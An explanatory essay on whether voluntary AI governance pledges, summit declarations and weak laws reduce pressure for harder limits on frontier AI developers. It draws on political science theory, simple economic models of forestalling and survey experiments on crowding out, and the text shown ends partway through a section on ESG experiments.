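# When AI governance agreements take the place of harder limits

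## What does it mean for an announced agreement to replace action?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, treaties and promises through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has taken the form of public announcements. Governments have signed declarations at international summits, companies have made pledges to heads of government, and a few legislatures have passed laws. Those who make these announcements generally present them as progress. When 15 AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, the White House said the commitments "mark a critical step toward developing responsible AI", as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records.

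Some observers suspect that announcing a weak agreement can do harm, because people who wanted action see that something has happened and press less for rules that would constrain developers. Others expect a weak first agreement to bring a stronger one sooner by giving governments practice and a text to build on.

Early in the debate on AI ethics, the philosopher Floridi saw both dangers and benefits in self-regulation. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), he defined "ethics lobbying" as the misuse of ethical codes to delay, weaken or avoid necessary laws, or to prevent their enforcement. He argued that the delay can do much damage even if the tactic is short-sighted because legislation eventually catches up. But he also valued self-regulation as a complement to law, especially where no law yet exists. In 2021, he added that soft rules could serve as "sandpits"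 for testing solutions before legislators adopt them.

### Milestones, promises and limits

A *governance milestone* is a publicly announced agreement, pledge, declaration or law that its makers present as progress in governing AI. A typical example is the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted in May 2024 at an international AI summit in South Korea, six months after the first such summit, held at Bletchley in England. It called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, for compatible national rules, and for a larger network of AI safety institutes, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, but it did not restrict any company.

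A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that no one can legally enforce. The 2023 White House commitments are the clearest example. A company that broke one might be embarrassed, but the pledge itself gave no court or regulator the power to punish it. Voluntary measures have the advantage of letting companies try different ways of meeting them and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies can also revise their commitments on their own, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. President Donald Trump called the accord that he and AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it is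 voluntary in the sense used here.

A rule is *binding* when a public authority can enforce it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding laws for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws' requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A binding rule can still be lenient or unclear. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI did not report one in May 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this.

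*Harder limits* are enforceable restrictions that impose real costs on developers. Approval before release is a simple example. A promise to test a model costs a company little if it meant to test the model anyway, whereas a regulator with the power to refuse approval can keep a finished product off the market. In early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of them law, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared: Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. These bills and a few other proposals contain the main harder limits now in dispute:

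- Approval before release: under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission to release an advanced model.
- Power to block: all three bills would let the government stop a dangerous model.
- Embedded evaluators: under the SAFE AI Act, government staff inside the companies would test models before any deployment, internal or external.
- Liability: the same bill would make developers answer for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence.
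- Caps on capability growth: the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to bounds on how fast capabilities grow.
- A shutdown duty: the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would oblige developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.
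- Prohibition: Sen. Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Supporters of these measures often contrast them with promises. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that the SAFE AI Act would adapt as the technology changes "so Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and the idea of independent monitors inside them, but argued that it takes legislation to require such monitors of every company.

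### The counterfactual test

*Displacement* happens when a milestone reduces the pressure for harder limits below what it would have been otherwise. An observer can try to measure the pressure after the announcement, but no one can observe what the pressure would have been in the same months without it.

A pledge's effect on public support is the difference between support after the pledge and what support would have been without it. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters favour approval before release in the month before a pledge, and 55 per cent in the month after. The pledge appears to have displaced five points of support. But if support was already falling and would have reached 50 per cent without the pledge, the pledge raised it by five points. If a frightening accident that month would otherwise have pushed support to 65 per cent, the pledge lowered it by ten points. A pledge can also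 displace support while polls stay flat, if support would otherwise have risen.

Scholars of international treaties faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. Several had found that states generally comply with their treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras probably chose easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only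 that a treaty required little.

Downs and his colleagues proposed judging a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating that baseline from either the state of affairs when the parties signed or a projection of the trend up to that point, and admitted that both estimates were crude. Either method can also be used to estimate how much political pressure there would have been without an agreement. The projection is usually safer because public attention is rarely constant. But governments and companies tend to announce agreements when demand for action is unusually high, and a projection that includes that peak will predict more pressure than was likely to last.

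The same test applies to the hope that a weak agreement will act as a *stepping stone*, making a stronger one more likely or bringing it sooner. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the summits with leading some countries to give AI governance a higher priority, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. This is better evidence of a connection than the fact that the code came after the summits. But the summits were a stepping stone in the full sense only if they made the code stronger, more likely or earlier than it would otherwise have been, and the EU was already writing rules for such models when the summits began.

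### Three other reasons why no law might follow

A weak agreement followed by no law is the pattern that most often prompts talk of displacement. At least three other explanations fit it.

Perhaps the law never had a majority. Congress was deadlocked on AI before the White House accord, so the accord cannot have caused the deadlock. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has also stalled repeatedly. In mid-September 2026, two weeks before the accord, Sen. Rick Scott listed other things that Congress had failed to do and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" In the same week Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill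 switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three AI proposals in the Senate.

The milestone could still have prolonged the lack of a majority. Majorities depend partly on pressure, and a bill that is thirty votes short one year may be ten short the next if people keep pushing. There was real pressure at the time. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Sens. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The lack of a majority therefore rules out the claim that a milestone killed a law that was about to pass, but leaves open whether it set back the campaign for that law.

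Attention might also have faded by itself. Sen. Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", and if he is right, pressure rises after alarming events and then subsides. Political moods also shift for other reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how safety was a leading concern for many policymakers and developers in 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Later the US federal government grew more worried about overregulation and actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The first summit and the White House commitments also date from 2023, so a timeline alone cannot separate their effect from the change of mood. Comparing cases would help more. If concern fell just as fast in a country or on an issue where the alarm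 was similar but nobody announced an agreement, the announcement probably did not cause the fall.

The last possibility is that the same opponents who blocked the law also weakened the agreement. On 14 September 2026 Trump rejected calls for AI regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the voluntary accord. White House opposition would be enough to explain both the soft agreement and the missing statute, without one having caused the other. As with the orchestras, people who dislike strict rules will choose an agreement that contains none. Of the three explanations, this is the hardest to tell apart from displacement, because an opponent may offer a weak agreement precisely to relieve the pressure. Even with proof of that motive,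 one would still have to show that the offer led other people to ask for less.

### Whose pressure?

Those other people fall into at least four groups, and a milestone can affect each of them differently.

The public is the largest group and the easiest to poll, but most of its members never write to a legislator or change their vote over AI. Campaigners are few, and they follow the details. An organisation that drafts its own liability bill is unlikely to mistake a pledge for a law, though its donors might. Legislators and officials decide what becomes law, and they have reasons for acting or waiting that have little to do with opinion polls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that on the day of the accord, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Other governments, the fourth group,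 may copy a milestone, build on it or stay away, and a single government may do more than one of these. China signed at Bletchley, declined to sign the Seoul Declaration, then signed again at the next summit, in Paris.

Evidence about one group does not carry over to another. A survey experiment showing that a pledge reassures ordinary voters is not evidence that it reassures a committee chair, who may have read it and thought it worthless. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and infer from a legislature's inaction that demand for action has fallen, when demand may in fact be growing. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described roughly this situation in September 2026, when pressure on Congress was mounting and lawmakers could agree on little about what to do.

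### What an observer could count

Polls are the natural place to start, provided they ask about specific rules. Support for a rule such as approval before release can drop while general worry about AI stays high, so questions about general worry could miss displacement. Measuring a change in support takes at least two polls with the same wording, one before the milestone and one after.

Bills leave a better record, though the raw count is close to useless. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress, but *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) noted that some of them were meant to help the industry grow. How far the bills advance is more informative. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Co-sponsors also matter because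 they show who is willing to be associated with a particular text. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the revised version by early December, while the stricter SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, so looking at only one of those bills would give a misleading picture of Republican support.

To measure campaign activity, an observer can track spending, staff, demonstrations and draft laws, but should also record what the campaigners are asking for. A group that stops demanding licensing and starts monitoring a pledge may be just as busy, but it is putting less pressure on decision-makers to adopt harder limits. A signing ceremony produces many news articles about AI governance, so the observer should count how many mention harder limits and check whether that number drops in the months after the ceremony.

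The remaining sign is the official timetable, which includes dates for hearings, votes and consultations, and the dates on which rules take effect. Even a strong text can include long delays. Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would start only after 18 months. It also matters which promise a date belongs to. The White House task force on AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the September accord already included outside auditing, so this deadline is part of the accord rather than separate evidence of pressure towards harder limits.

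## How could declaring progress lower the pressure for more?

A milestone can displace harder limits only if people who would have demanded a strict law ask for less, ask later or stop asking. The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of how this happens in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960). He wanted to explain why the American public seldom complained when many of the business regulations Congress passed to protect it did little. He studied *quiescence*, the visible absence of demands, rather than apathy, the usual explanation, because apathy is a state of mind that nobody can observe. A group may be quiet because it does not care, sees no hope or has got what it wanted. Edelman focused on the satisfied groups and argued that governments can satisfy people with resources (goods, or freedom to act) or with symbols that suggest a threat is under control.

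### Symbolic reassurance

Edelman developed the idea in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), whose main passages are quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). He contrasted small, organised groups, which have precise information and want specific things, with large, unorganised ones, which have inexact information and respond to signs that someone is dealing with a threat. One law can satisfy both, because its title and stated purpose reassure the large group while its details and enforcement give the small group what it wants. Edelman expected the provisions that shift the fewest resources to get the most publicity. His boldest claim was that the organised groups can then take more than they could have with no law at all, because nobody is watching them any longer.

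Edelman's later paper, *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), describes the conditions under which this works. People must be anxious about something they cannot cope with alone, and they must be unable to tell what the government's action achieves. For example, if a private gas or electric utility raised its rates at will every year or two, customers would protest and demand tight regulation or public ownership. When a state commission approves the same increases, few do. Customers cannot see what the rates would have been without the commission, and it seems reasonable to suppose they would have been higher. Anxious people want to believe that they are safe, so they assume the measure achieves its announced purpose. This does not require anyone to lie to them, and Edelman thought that the most powerful symbols come from officials who believe in them.

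This mechanism mainly lowers pressure from members of the public who do not feel the problem directly. Edelman wrote that civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals whose own rights were fairly safe, but not a Black person whom the police had beaten after a false arrest. The risk of an AI catastrophe meets both of Edelman's conditions unusually well, because the fear is real and hardly any voter can judge whether a company's safety framework reduces the danger. A summit declaration is unlikely to reassure an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator, because she can understand her situation without an expert.

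The theory has two problems. Edelman inferred reassurance largely from silence, which by his own account can also come from a sense of futility. And a reader of the Econlib essay asked why an industry would fight a new regulator that was only a symbol. That question is worth asking of any milestone, because strong opposition from the companies concerned suggests that a measure has some substance, although they may also fight a weak measure because they fear what it could become. Not all reassurance is deceptive, either. Boussaguet and Faucher, in *What Is the Symbolic?*, describe how European leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic, and French leaders after the terrorist attacks of 2015, used symbols to create solidarity as well as to claim legitimacy for their decisions.

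### Attention that fades anyway

The economist Anthony Downs (not the Downs of the treaty study) thought that the public would lose interest with or without a reassuring law. His article *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), quoted at length in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), describes five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed. Then dramatic events alarm everyone, but people are cheerfully confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth they become discouraged or bored, or push the subject out of their minds, and by then they are usually turning to a newer issue. Finally the problem enters what Downs called a "twilight realm", where interest revives only now and then.

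This cycle doesn't need a milestone to run, but a milestone can still do damage through its timing. If strong public interest lasts a year and governments spend that year negotiating a pledge when they would otherwise have been writing a law, a proposal for harder limits will arrive in the fourth stage, when fewer people care. A pledge may also add to the confidence people feel in the second stage.

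Downs expected attention to remain above its starting level after a surge. Governments create agencies and programmes during the surge, and these nearly always outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

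That figure probably overstates the lasting effect. The data for the 1930s cover only seven years, while those for the 1970s run to the middle of 1982, so there was more time for events to occur in the later periods. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, had 16 events in the 1930s and averaged about 16 per decade after the peak. Reorganising an agency is also a loose measure of policy, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledged. Still, the pattern fits Downs's claim that the decline is only partial. Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs leaves unclear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. If they discover them afterwards, an agency with staff and a budget is already in place to defend the policy.

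People can also stop paying attention to an issue while still supporting action on it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of American polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. In such a period, legislators hear less about the issue from voters who would still back a strict law if one were proposed.

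According to Downs, problems go through the cycle if most people do not suffer from them, if the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. The risks of frontier AI currently fit the first two conditions reasonably well but not the third, because new models and incidents keep AI in the news. This coverage may prolong or restart the second stage.

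### The belief that someone is fixing it

A person can also decide, without being soothed, that a law would now add too little to be worth the trouble. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), by the economist Thomas Lyon, describes how industries encourage this conclusion. After a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey showed that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power firms. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. Its aims included regaining trust and forestalling heavy government intervention. Lyon writes that coordinated action of this kind can convince politicians and the public that the most urgent problems are solved and that their effort would do more good elsewhere.

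Unlike Edelman's reassurance, this works on people who follow the subject closely. Malhotra (2019), a political scientist who has tested the idea in experiments, says firms send the signal to activists and politicians as well as citizens. He suggests, for example, that stock exchanges' automatic trading halts may head off a tax or a ban on high-frequency trading. The belief may also be correct. If a voluntary measure removes most of a harm, people have good reason to want a law less, and a fall in pressure then doesn't show that anyone has fooled the public.

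### Politicians, coalitions and talks

Politicians have a further reason to stop early. The first public action on a problem lets them tell voters that they have dealt with it. A second, stricter one brings less new credit and makes more enemies, because harder limits cost somebody money. Politicians also tend to get credit before the results are in. Edelman noted that presidents became more popular after dramatic acts whether or not the acts succeeded, including Kennedy after the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. On this reasoning, politicians get most of the political reward from a signing ceremony on the day. But they can also win credit by returning to the same problem. Edelman observed that politicians kept winning votes by promising to strengthen regulatory laws that had protected consumers poorly for decades.

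Coalitions for regulation usually contain people who want different amounts of it. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators would vote for a licensing bill, but 12 of them decide that a pledge on testing is enough. The bill now has 48 votes and fails, even though its remaining supporters are as determined as before. A modest shift in opinion across the chamber has changed the result. Groups can lose money and members in a similar way. Edelman argued that militant groups gain followers and funds at the expense of moderate ones when conflict escalates, and that moderates and compromisers gain when it eases. A milestone that both sides welcome eases the conflict, so it helps organisations that negotiate more than those that demand harder limits. Opponents may then find it easier to dismiss the groups left outside as extreme, though those groups no longer have to soften their demands to keep moderate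 partners.

Ongoing talks can have the same effect as an agreement. Officials can say that a law would be premature while companies are drafting standards, and each new round of talks gives them another reason to say it. This affects legislators and civil servants more than campaigners. It also suits other governments, which can wait for the outcome of an international process before passing their own laws.

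Lyon also argues that the prospect of voluntary programmes can strengthen opposition to regulation. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes, but it had given them up by June. Later that year it offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. These programmes couldn't have caused the defeat, because they came after it. But Lyon argues that a company has more reason to spend money to defeat a bill if it expects a friendly voluntary programme to follow. A government with a record of falling back on pledges may therefore face stiffer resistance to its next bill, even before it announces any new pledges.

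### How a pledge can raise the pressure

Governments and companies that sign an agreement concede that there is a problem. This can matter for years because, as Peters and Hogwood explain, a new issue first has to be accepted as the government's business. Once a programme exists, that question is settled, and people argue instead about whether the programme is good enough. A company that has promised to guard against dangerous uses of its models will find it hard to tell a legislature later that the danger is science fiction.

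A pledge can also show that restraint is affordable. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to halve their production of CFCs, a family of refrigerants and propellants. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, DuPont, the world's largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999, and in June 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out. Many observers credited DuPont with prompting the stricter rule. Lyon's explanation is that regulators learned more about the cost of doing without CFCs from DuPont's offer than they could have from lobbying. But DuPont had a lead in the substitutes and stood to gain more than anyone from a ban, so the case is a poor guide to companies that would lose from a stricter rule.

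Other firms may not follow a good example unless a law makes them. Lyon reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a plant in Michigan by 37 per cent, which saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none accepted. A campaigner could cite both the savings and the refusals to argue for a binding rule.

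Companies that have already spent money on restraint may want their rivals to do the same. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level, testified in favour of a mandatory climate law, provided that the law gave credit for past cuts. The George W. Bush administration pressed industry for voluntary pledges, which Lyon expected to reduce the demand for legislation. It also promised companies that acted early credits that would be worth something only if Congress imposed limits. The same policy could therefore reduce the demand for a binding law and give some companies a reason to support one.

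Finally, critics can check a company's conduct against a written pledge. If a company promises to publish its safety tests before each release, a journalist can check on release day whether it has done so, as researchers have checked companies against the White House commitments of 2023. A more precise promise has less of the ambiguity on which the reassurance Edelman describes depends, while a promise to develop AI responsibly gives critics almost nothing to check. When a milestone sets up an agency, it also creates jobs for people to work on the problem, although governments sometimes create institutions so that they will do nothing.

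### The cheapest pledge that keeps campaigners at home

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turns part of this into an economic model, adapted from the study of how established firms keep new competitors out of a market. In the standard version, the established firm invests so that a newcomer would lose money, for example by building more capacity than it needs. In this version, the newcomer is the public, which enters politics by informing itself, organising and lobbying, all of which take money and effort. Firms can discourage this by restraining themselves. Their restraint makes the public better off, and with enough of it, a law would add too little to be worth a campaign.

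Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an industry does 100 points of harm to the public without limits and would do 20 under a law. A campaign for the law burdens the public as much as 30 points of harm would, and it succeeds half the time. Success would prevent 80 points of harm, which makes the expected gain 40 points. That leaves 10 points after subtracting the burden of the campaign, so the public will campaign.

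Now suppose the industry pledges to cut harm to 79 and does so. A law would remove a further 59 points. An even chance of that is worth 29.5 points to the public, slightly less than the 30 it would lose by campaigning, so it doesn't campaign. It gains a certain 21 points from the pledge, which is more than the 10 it could expect from campaigning with no pledge, but less than the 80 a law would have delivered.

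If *L* is the harm under a law, *c* the cost of a campaign and *p* its chance of success, a campaign stops being worthwhile once the firms' pledge brings harm below *L* + *c*/*p*. Here that is 20 + 30/0.5, or 80, so a pledge that brings harm down to 79 is enough. The smallest pledge that works reduces harm by the net value of the campaign divided by its chance of success (10/0.5, or 20 points). Since dividing by a probability never makes a number smaller, in this simple version an honest pledge that keeps the public quiet always leaves it at least as well off as the campaign would have done on average.

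Maxwell and colleagues reached the related but more guarded conclusion that, under some conditions, self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. They also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by the growth in conservation groups' membership. This supports the idea that firms respond to political pressure, but people who join conservation groups may also boycott, sue or choose cleaner products, so fear of a law may not be the only cause.

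The good result in the illustration depends on the pledge surviving a failed campaign. If the firms can threaten to withdraw it as soon as anyone lobbies for a law, campaigning becomes riskier. A campaign then leads to harm of either 20 or 100 with equal chances, an average of 60, and campaigning itself adds a burden of 30, for a total of 90. A pledge to cut harm to 89 is now enough to keep the public from campaigning, so harm falls by 11 points instead of 21. Voluntary commitments are easy to withdraw, which is one reason to expect less of them than the basic model predicts.

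### When nobody can check, and when campaigning gets cheaper

Suppose next that the public believes the pledge has cut harm to 79, while the true figure is 97. The public stays quiet for the same reason as before, but it is worse off than with no pledge, because it gains 3 points instead of the 10 it could have expected from campaigning. Had people known the true figure, they would have campaigned, since half of the remaining 77 points is 38.5, well above the cost. In this example, a pledge that people take at face value harms them whenever it removes fewer than 10 points. If it removes 15, they have still missed a worthwhile campaign, but they are better off than with no pledge.

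Suppose an incident then reduces the burden of campaigning to 10, because journalists are calling, volunteers are signing up and legislators are returning phone calls. An honest pledge of 79 no longer prevents a campaign, since the expected gain from campaigning is still 29.5. To prevent one, the firms must now bring harm down to 40, where a campaign would only break even. The public then gets 60 points instead of 21, without a law or a campaign. How much the firms have to offer therefore depends on how easily people could organise against them.

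Lyon is fairly relaxed about forestalling because, he argues, if an industry does too little, activists can still press for a law with the political resources they saved by not campaigning earlier. They may even get a stronger law by building on what the industry has already done. This argument depends on whether those resources last. Saved money does, but volunteers drift away, staff take other jobs and, if Anthony Downs was right, the public gets bored. Suppose the campaign disbands after the pledge, and rebuilding it would raise the cost of campaigning from 30 to 45. Since a law is worth an expected 40 at most, the firms could drop the pledge altogether and return to a harm of 100 without facing a campaign.

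### What changes when everyone can wait

In the illustration, the firms make one offer and the public gives one answer. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a dynamic model in which firms, activists and a regulator can act now or wait to see what the others do. Activists can also pressure a firm directly with a boycott. Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

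A regulator may wait too long to act if it overestimates the chance that the industry will limit itself. Suppose, as a separate illustration, that the harms above are yearly amounts and that a law would cost a regulator 200 points to write and enforce. If there is an even chance each year that the industry will adopt equally strict limits unprompted, a year's delay causes 80 points of avoidable harm and saves an average of 100 in administration. Waiting makes sense, and by the same calculation it will make sense again next year. But if the true chance is one in ten, a regulator that keeps waiting will allow ten years of avoidable harm on average, or 800 points, to save 200. Companies can prolong this mistake with little effort by keeping talks going and issuing hopeful statements.

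Egorov and Harstad also find that when no regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit from being able to pressure them. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to keep it from stepping in, and activists' ability to pressure them directly leaves activists worse off and firms better off. So a pledge that benefits activists in one country can leave them worse off in another. American campaigners who extract a promise from an AI company while Congress is deadlocked give up little, but if a regulator was about to impose a rule, they may have helped the company avoid it.

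### When does forestalling hurt the public?

In these models, the public loses when it overestimates what a pledge does, when firms can withdraw the pledge after the campaign has dissolved, or when a regulator waits too long in the hope of voluntary action. A weak pledge alone is not enough to cause that loss, because people who recognize its limits can keep campaigning, and in the illustration they have good reason to.

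The answer also depends on who counts as the public. The illustration treats it as a single person who suffers the harm and pays for the campaign, but a few organisations do most of the campaigning and everyone shares the benefit. For people who don't campaign, the 30 points that campaigning costs don't count, so the campaign was worth an expected 40 points, while the honest pledge brings 21. The pledge saves the campaigners the cost of a campaign but leaves everyone else 19 points worse off on average. This is why it matters so much that the result of Maxwell and colleagues is conditional on including the costs of influencing policy. People in other countries, who suffer some of the harm and have no say in whether the campaign goes ahead, are in the same position as those who don't campaign.

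The models are also least reassuring about sudden harms. A public that has trusted an empty pledge can recover if an incident exposes it and makes campaigning easy while most of the damage is still to come. Chemical plants and refrigerants gave people that kind of warning. Many proposals for harder limits on frontier AI are motivated by the worry that the first unmistakable incident could itself be the catastrophe.

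## Do pledges and small steps reduce support for regulation in experiments?

The economic models of forestalling assume that people want a law less once companies have restrained themselves. Researchers can test this by telling a randomly chosen group about a voluntary measure, telling another group nothing, and asking both whether they support a law. Because the groups are random, researchers can use the uninformed group's answers to estimate how much the informed group would have supported the law without hearing about the measure, which nobody can observe in real politics. They call the effect *crowding out* if the informed group supports the law less, and *crowding in* if it supports the law more.

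### A promise from a whole industry

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition for action on climate change. The officials took part in two rounds, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

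Each participant considered some of six possible laws. Five would have banned genetically modified foods, neonicotinoids (insecticides that may kill bees), plastic packaging for food and drink, the sale of bluefin tuna, and wind turbines where they might endanger birds. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Participants read an argument on each side and gave their opinion of the law. They then imagined that companies had volunteered to do something less drastic, and gave their opinion of the law again.

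The imagined promises varied in *breadth* (the share of the industry that joined) and *depth* (how far the promise went beyond existing law and practice). Either all or half of the companies joined. Carmakers promised either 50 miles per gallon or 40, and 40 was close to what the law already required. Tuna companies promised to stay out of either 40 or 20 per cent of the waters where bluefin live. After the second answer, the researchers switched the breadth, kept the depth the same and asked a third time.

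Participants answered on a seven-step scale, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale, so one step equals about 17 points. The table shows the average fall in support after the first promise each person read about.

| Group | All companies, deep promise | All companies, shallow promise | Half the companies, deep promise | Half the companies, shallow promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 19 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
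| Petition signers | 21 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Officials, 2015 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Voters also became less supportive of regulation. Their support fell more when every company made a promise than when half did, and they did not distinguish between deep promises and shallow ones.

Activists moved further than officials, perhaps because most of them were supporters who paid dues, subscribed to emails or signed a petition, rather than organisers, who might be expected to read the details closely. They probably also began with more enthusiasm for the laws, which left more room for it to fall.

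### Why a few holdouts matter so much

In every row of the table, a shallow promise from everyone reduced support for regulation at least twice as much as a deep promise from half. If people cared only about the total harm, the two kinds of promise would reduce support about equally, because half the tuna industry staying out of 40 per cent of the waters, for example, protects roughly as many fish as the whole industry staying out of 20 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the table averages over all the issues and this arithmetic works for only some of them, but the gap is large.

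In 2016 Malhotra and colleagues tested breadth more closely by showing officials promises from 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 per cent of an industry. In responses to the first promise each official read about, support for the law fell by 5 points at 50 per cent, 3 at 55, 4 at 75, 8 at 95 and 15 at 100. With only about 120 officials at each level, the first three figures are indistinguishable. The jump between 95 and 100 per cent is more reliable because it also appears when the researchers use all the answers, which show falls of about 8 points and 13 or 14 points. A promise that one company in twenty refused to join therefore reduced support by only a little more than half as much as a unanimous one. On fuel economy the fall was 6 points at 95 per cent and 15 at 100.

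A likely reason is that only a law can bind companies that refuse to volunteer. While some companies refuse, the law still has a purpose, and the companies that volunteered have a grievance against those that did not. Breadth is also easier to judge. People readily understand "all companies", but few know whether 40 per cent of the bluefin's waters is a lot.

The design also made breadth stand out, because each participant saw two levels of breadth but only one of depth, and the questions about half an industry stated that the other companies would do nothing. Among Audubon affiliates, a promise from half the companies lowered support by about 3 to 6 points when it came first, but by almost nothing when it followed a promise from all of them, presumably because it then seemed disappointing. The table avoids this order effect by using only the first promise, and breadth still had more effect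 than depth in all three groups.

Asking the same people for their opinions before and after might also have encouraged them to change their answers. To check, Malhotra and colleagues ran two more experiments in 2018, one on neonicotinoids with 2,016 people and one on tuna with 2,012, in which some participants gave their opinions only afterward. The effects were about the same.

Other limits are harder to remove. Participants had to assume that every company kept its promises, so the experiments measure the effect of a pledge that everyone believes. Most of the laws were outright bans, which make a voluntary measure look like a natural compromise. Support for a moderate rule might fall less. Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials took part. About three quarters of those in the first round and 80 per cent in the second worked in local government, so the results are weak evidence of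 how members of Congress would respond.

### Coca-Cola, Walmart and a failed replication

Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, used real company material instead of imagined promises. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for corporate good works.) They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, representative of the US population, and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

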